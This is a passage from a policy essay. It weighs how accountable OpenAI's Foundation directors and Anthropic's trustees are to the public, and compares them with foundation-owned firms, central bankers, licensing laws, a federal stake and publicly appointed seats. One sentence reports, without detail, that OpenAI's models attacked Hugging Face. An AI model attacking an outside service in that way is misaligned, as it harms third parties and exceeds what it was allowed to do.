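| Controlling economic stake? | Usually; large shareholding with extra votes | No | Large minority stake; appoints the directors | No economic stake; elects four of seven directors |
| Constant need for outside capital? | Usually not | Relied on its owner | Yes | Yes |
| Who appoints the guardians? | Usually the sitting board, under the charter | Sitting independent directors, until the owner intervened | The Foundation's board | Sitting trustees, after consulting the company |
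| Public supervision? | Danish Business Authority | None | Two state attorneys general | None over the trustees specifically |

OpenAI is closer to the Danish model than Anthropic is in both economic stake and supervision. But a structure can last even when those who hold the votes have little economic stake. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares and has no votes, while a separate trust has nearly all the votes and almost no economic stake. Most of Bosch's profits belong to the charity, which has no reason to fight the people who vote, whereas Anthropic's belong mainly to investors, founders and employees.

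Anthropic's founders also hold 50.1% of the general vote, which makes the company resemble a family firm. The Danish results give some reason to think committed founders can protect a company from outsiders, but founders may retire, fall out with each other or change their minds.

In all four columns, the guardians normally choose their own successors, so how they get their seats doesn't explain much. It matters more whether anyone else can change the rules and whether the guardians are independent of the managers they oversee. OpenAI does badly on independence because its two boards overlap heavily.

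Both labs differ most from the lasting cases in their need for capital. Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies that can finance much of their expansion from their own cash flow, but doubt it would suit every company. A foundation that refuses to dilute its holding can accept slow growth. OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share offering and the accompanying private sale that November. Each has made commitments it can meet only by growing quickly or raising still more. No company in the Danish research, and neither of the failures, needed money on this scale; Unilever bought all of Ben & Jerry's for $326 million.

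None of these companies made something that a government might consider decisive in war. DeepMind came closest, and its founders' limits on military use did not last. But Google was a willing supplier, so the case shows how a commercial owner behaves, not whether a foundation or trust could resist a government determined to have the technology.

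## Do foundation directors and trustees answer to the public?

Even if both structures held perfectly against commercial pressure, about fifteen people would have the final say over two of the world's leading AI companies, and the public would have no vote on who they were. In that case, the OpenAI Foundation's directors would halt a dangerous model however much it cost the Foundation, and Anthropic's trustees would replace any director they had elected who put revenue ahead of safety. Investors, suppliers, employees and founders could not stop either group.

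### The four tests, if the structures hold

The Foundation does best on legal constraint. A state can enforce its directors' duty to the mission, and OpenAI has made specific written promises to two elected attorneys general. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* quotes California's Rob Bonta promising to keep "a close eye on OpenAI" and Delaware's Kathy Jennings saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), an advisory panel that OpenAI convened, wrote that this supervision "gives democratic oversight force and credibility".

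An attorney general can act against directors only if they breach their duties. If the directors carefully and honestly decided to release a model that most Americans thought too dangerous, no official could dismiss them for poor judgement. The closest the public can come to removing a director is to elect a tougher attorney general, who could ask a court to remove one for misconduct.

The Foundation's claim to authorisation is even weaker. Bonta and Jennings considered whether a charity would keep its purpose and a fair share of its assets, then agreed not to object to a restructuring. Nobody asked them, or any legislature, whether a private body should control technology that might decide a war. Disclosure is also poor. Not For Private Gain could find nothing public about how often OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general, what they discuss, or whether the Foundation's board has its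 own lawyers. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because the law requires so little disclosure.

Anthropic's trust has no public authorisation, because its powers come from a private agreement and no official had to approve them. Trustees serve one-year terms, but their fellow trustees decide whether to renew them. Shareholders, whose influence the trust was meant to limit, are the outsiders with the clearest power to end it, and they need 85% of the vote. If even they could not end the trust, nobody outside Anthropic could.

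Anthropic's trustees have a legal duty to follow the trust's purpose, though the power to enforce it lies mainly with the company and its large shareholders. Anthropic now discloses somewhat more than OpenAI, since it has filed the trust agreement and must keep reporting to investors as a listed company. But the trustees do not have to publish their votes, their advice or their reasons.

The law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) wrote in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that under both designs "no one controls the board but the board itself." They worried that it would be hard to hold such a board to account for self-dealing, incompetence or a misguided understanding of its mission. A structure that fully withstood pressure from investors might prevent most self-dealing, but it would not correct sincere directors or trustees who were wrong about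 what humanity needed.

### Judges, central bankers and good results

A defender of the labs could accept all this and argue that it doesn't matter, because democracies deliberately give some decisions to people whom voters cannot dismiss. A judge who had to win an election next month might convict an unpopular defendant on thin evidence, and a central banker who needed the president's approval might cut interest rates too far before a vote. Decisions about dangerous AI models are also technical, and politicians may be tempted to get them wrong. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that governments may become the most dangerous actors if they enter an arms race over AI. A president who wanted an AI system to watch his opponents would find it harder to get one from a lab overseen by people he could neither appoint nor dismiss.

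Political theory offers some support for this defence. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from decisions that express what citizens want, from output legitimacy, which comes from decisions that serve citizens' common interest and solve problems they cannot solve alone or through markets. Preventing an AI disaster is clearly such a problem. If output legitimacy were enough, trustees who prevented a disaster would have earned their authority no matter who chose them.

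Scharpf's version of output legitimacy, however, requires both good results and institutions that stop the powerful from abusing their position or serving themselves. He lists individual rights, independent courts, checks and balances, and officials who answer directly or indirectly to voters. Trustees with an excellent record would still lack most of these. The argument from results also requires results to judge. When a central bank misjudges inflation, critics can point to the figures and the bank can change course, but the worst mistakes with AI might happen only once and might leave nobody able to correct them.

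Foundation directors and trustees also differ from judges and central bankers in how they get the job, as Ben Bernanke's career illustrates. President George W. Bush nominated him to chair the Federal Reserve, and the Senate confirmed him. For a second term he needed a nomination from President Barack Obama and another Senate vote, which he won by 70 to 30. Congress had set the Federal Reserve's goals in a law that it could change, and he regularly had to explain his decisions to its committees. In 2026 the existing trustees of Anthropic's trust elected Bernanke to join them, after consulting the company. He brought the same expertise to both jobs, but only his power at the Federal Reserve came from elected representatives, who could take it back.

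Voters cannot overrule a particular decision by a judge or central banker, but their representatives choose who makes it, write the law behind it, and can amend that law. Voters cannot overrule OpenAI's foundation directors or Anthropic's trustees either, and elected representatives have none of those controls over them. A legislature could pass a law limiting the Foundation or the trust, but it would be regulating a private body rather than instructing one it had created.

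*Legitimacy Challenges to Central Banks* examines the complaint that central banks' policies have unintended effects on inequality and the environment, and observes that independent agencies are generally thought to need limits on their discretion. Central banks at least have fairly narrow goals, such as inflation of about 2%, so outsiders can tell when they miss them. No comparable figure shows whether AI "benefits all of humanity". Directors and trustees with such a broad goal have more room to apply their own values than central bankers do, so they need a stronger mandate.

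Scharpf also describes a problem that better appointments would not solve. When Germany's central bank set interest rates for Germany, it could put people out of work in France, where nobody had voted for any German official. Both labs say they serve humanity, so most of the people they affect would be in the same position as the French even if the US Senate confirmed every trustee.

### The older complaint about foundations

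People questioned the power of philanthropic foundations long before AI labs existed. The political theorist Rob Reich argues that large-scale giving turns private wealth into public influence. Stanford PACS's *Just Giving*, which presents his book of that name, calls this power "largely unaccountable, often perpetual, and lavishly tax-advantaged". His criticism applies especially to the OpenAI Foundation. A typical foundation influences schools or hospitals by funding them, but this one also appoints the directors of a company whose products more than a billion people may come to depend on. Anthropic's trust has no fortune to give away, so the criticism of tax advantages matters less there, but its trustees are just as free of outside control.

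Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich by someone who had recently gone to work at a foundation, argues that Reich views accountability too formally. It defines accountability as vulnerability to other people's opinions and possible control, however that vulnerability arises. Supreme Court justices hold office for life, yet they often stay close to public opinion because they care about their reputations and fear what Congress might do. Foundations are more exposed, since they answer to the tax authorities and no constitutional doctrine protects them from angry legislators. The article adds that the real worry is wealth, because a rich individual can spend money on politics with less disclosure and fewer restrictions than a foundation.

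This reply is partly persuasive. The OpenAI Foundation faces more public scrutiny than a billionaire who owned a lab outright would, and OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control in 2025 partly because charities and former employees took their objections to the attorneys general. Reich himself sees uses for foundations, so the disagreement is mostly about how far to trust informal pressure.

This kind of accountability can probably be trusted for AI labs only while they remain weaker than the state. Legislators can frighten a foundation because they can tax it, regulate it or close it. The leaders of a lab with decisive military power would have much less to fear from Congress. Concern for reputation also restrains only conduct that people can see. If Anthropic's trustees gave bad advice about a model, or none, they would suffer no embarrassment unless somebody made that public.

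### Would law make the guardians unnecessary?

Some critics of the labs think AI should be regulated like nuclear power, which would make the search for a trustworthy owner a distraction. Most people don't know whether the owners of their nearest nuclear plant are public-spirited. They rely on a regulator that licenses the plant, inspects it and can shut it down.

In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and others wrote to the leaders of the US Senate (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also called for mandatory, independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". That week, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that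 Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws. The groups urged Congress not to do so in exchange for weaker federal standards.

A licensing law could pass tests that neither structure can pass by itself, because elected representatives would authorise a lab to build advanced models and a regulator could take that power away by revoking the licence. McDonnell and Rozenshtein discuss a version in which every AI developer needs a federal charter. The regulator could set rules for how the company governs itself, monitor it, and withdraw the charter if the company behaved unsafely enough. A law would also cover every developer in the country, not only the one that a cautious trust restrains.

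In Capitol Weekly's *Ensuring AI is democratic by design*, OpenAI argued that government moves deliberately for good reason, and that corporate structure is one way to bridge the gap while the technology advances quickly. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also doubt that ordinary regulation is adequate, because regulators usually know less than the companies they supervise, the industry may come to dominate them, and AI developers can move their research abroad.

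Speed is the strongest part of this argument. Suppose OpenAI's staff discover, three days before a model's release, that it can do something dangerous that no law covers. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could halt the release the same day. A regulator might not know the model existed, and a new statute would take months or years.

But the committee has this advantage only if someone tells it what is happening, and there is no sign that anyone told it before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A law could also remove much of the committee's advantage by giving government inspectors the same access and letting them order a temporary halt. Internal overseers are most useful for dangers that the law does not yet cover. They cannot set rules for other companies or decide how much risk the public should accept. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the greatest danger of these structures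 may be that they "lull regulators into a false sense of security", leaving a lab that has impressive trustees with less outside supervision than it needs.

### Six ways to make the structures more answerable

Reformers could instead try to connect the existing structures to the public. The main options would help with different tests:

| Repair | Authorisation | Removability | Legal constraint | Disclosure |
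| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish the trust and committee agreements | No | No | No | Yes, of the rules |
| Consult the public | Only if the result is binding | No | No | Slightly |
| Let outsiders sue | No | Only if a court orders removal | Yes | Yes, of evidence used in court |
| Put government evaluators inside labs | No | No | Yes, if they can enforce standards | Yes, to officials |
| Give the federal government a 5% stake | No | No | No | Little |
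| Let officials appoint some trustees | Partly | Partly, if they can also dismiss them | No | Partly, to officials |

Publishing the agreements would be the easiest step. Anthropic has already filed the trust agreement that AI Lab Watch wanted to see. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to publish the Safety and Security Committee's contract and the board resolution behind it, and points out that disclosing the wording would easily settle what counts as a "safety and security" decision. The main difficulty is that an agreement sets out the guardians' powers but doesn't show whether or how they have used them. Anthropic's filing showed how founders and employees could obstruct the trust, but it gave outsiders no way to stop them.

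OpenAI has consulted the public through its Nonprofit Commission, which spent three months in 2025 gathering views from more than 500 people and 100 organisations. The commission's members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta, and it avoided all contact with Altman to protect its independence. One member, Daniel Zingale, told Newsday that people wanted to know who was making the important choices about AI and where. The commission recommended regular public reports, including on how community feedback had changed what the nonprofit did.

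But OpenAI set the commission's question and decided what to do with the answers. Its board said it had convened the commission to learn how the company's philanthropy could address long-term problems in society. Participants in southern California had asked for communities to be able to "meaningfully govern" how resources are used. Others complained that organisations often consult people after making the important decisions. Taylor later credited the commission's recommendations with helping to shape the Foundation's grants, but nothing suggests that the public gained a say over who sits on its board or which models OpenAI releases. The citizens' assembly that Hélène Landemore proposes would be independent of the labs, but a company could also ignore its decisions unless a law made them binding.

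McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that directors who do not answer to shareholders also cannot be sued by them. Giving outsiders a right to sue would fill this gap, though they do not propose closing it. Congress is considering a narrower idea in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The act would not let anyone sue a lab for abandoning its mission.

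A broader right to sue would attract competitors as well as concerned citizens, as Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI showed. Judges would also have to decide whether a particular release benefited humanity, a question they have no special ability to answer. A legislature could reduce both problems by letting only approved public-interest groups sue, and only over specific duties, such as the duty of OpenAI Group's directors to ignore profit in safety decisions.

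The same discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI already hosts assessors from METR and other organisations, but only voluntarily. Evaluators with legal authority could check whether managers were giving directors and trustees accurate information, which neither OpenAI's old board nor the current committee could reliably do alone. But even with months of access, they could still lack an agreed way to decide whether a model was safe. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, relied on methods that do not yet exist. Transformer also reported that most of the discussion draft's measures would take 18 months to begin.

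### A federal stake

Altman has proposed giving the public a share of AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that he privately pitched a government stake to officials and outlined a public wealth fund in April 2026. Under the version that emerged in July, each leading US lab would donate 5% of its shares to such a fund (The Next Web, 2026). Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would take part.

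Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would go much further, taking half the voting shares of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in stock. His office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year. At the same rate, a 5% stake in those companies would pay about $100 per person each year.

That money could help distribute AI's benefits more fairly, but it would give the public almost no control. The Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and the trust and founders choose Anthropic's, so a 5% shareholder could not elect anyone at either company. Even Sanders's proposed 50% stake would not give the public control of either board under the present rules, because other classes of stock carry the votes that choose directors. His bill would have to override those arrangements, which would challenge the Foundation and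 the trust far more directly than a tax would.

The main difficulty is that a government stake would create a conflict of interest. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and warns that the government would then have a financial reason to help the company grow. Suppose regulators delayed a dangerous model and the developer's value fell from $3 trillion to $2.7 trillion. A government with a 5% stake would lose $15 billion because of its own regulators' decision. The conflict would be real, since the administration had delayed GPT-5.6 just days before Altman's proposal became public. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, also warned against government stakes, although he conceded that Sanders's idea appealed even to conservatives.

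### Public seats

McDonnell and Rozenshtein's most direct proposal is for the government to appoint one or a few directors, or non-voting observers, to AI companies' boards. They compare this with a proposal to give banking regulators a "golden share" in the largest banks. Government appointees would learn things that regulators otherwise would not, and the public would have some voice inside the company. McDonnell and Rozenshtein would not let officials choose a majority of the board. They also suggest letting employees or AI safety organisations fill some seats, though neither group could claim to represent the public as a whole.

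The same idea could apply one level up. If elected officials chose two of Anthropic's five trustees, or two members of the Foundation's board, that body would have some public authorisation for the first time. The public appointees could still lose every vote, so the gain would mostly be information and the chance to dissent publicly. A majority of public appointees would have real power, but whoever appointed them would come close to controlling the lab.

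Letting the government appoint trustees could be dangerous when the government is the source of pressure. If the president had been able to appoint Anthropic's trustees on his own and dismiss them at will, he might have settled the Pentagon dispute by replacing them. The usual protections for central bankers would reduce this risk. The president nominates them, the Senate must confirm them, and their terms are long and staggered, so one administration cannot easily replace them all.
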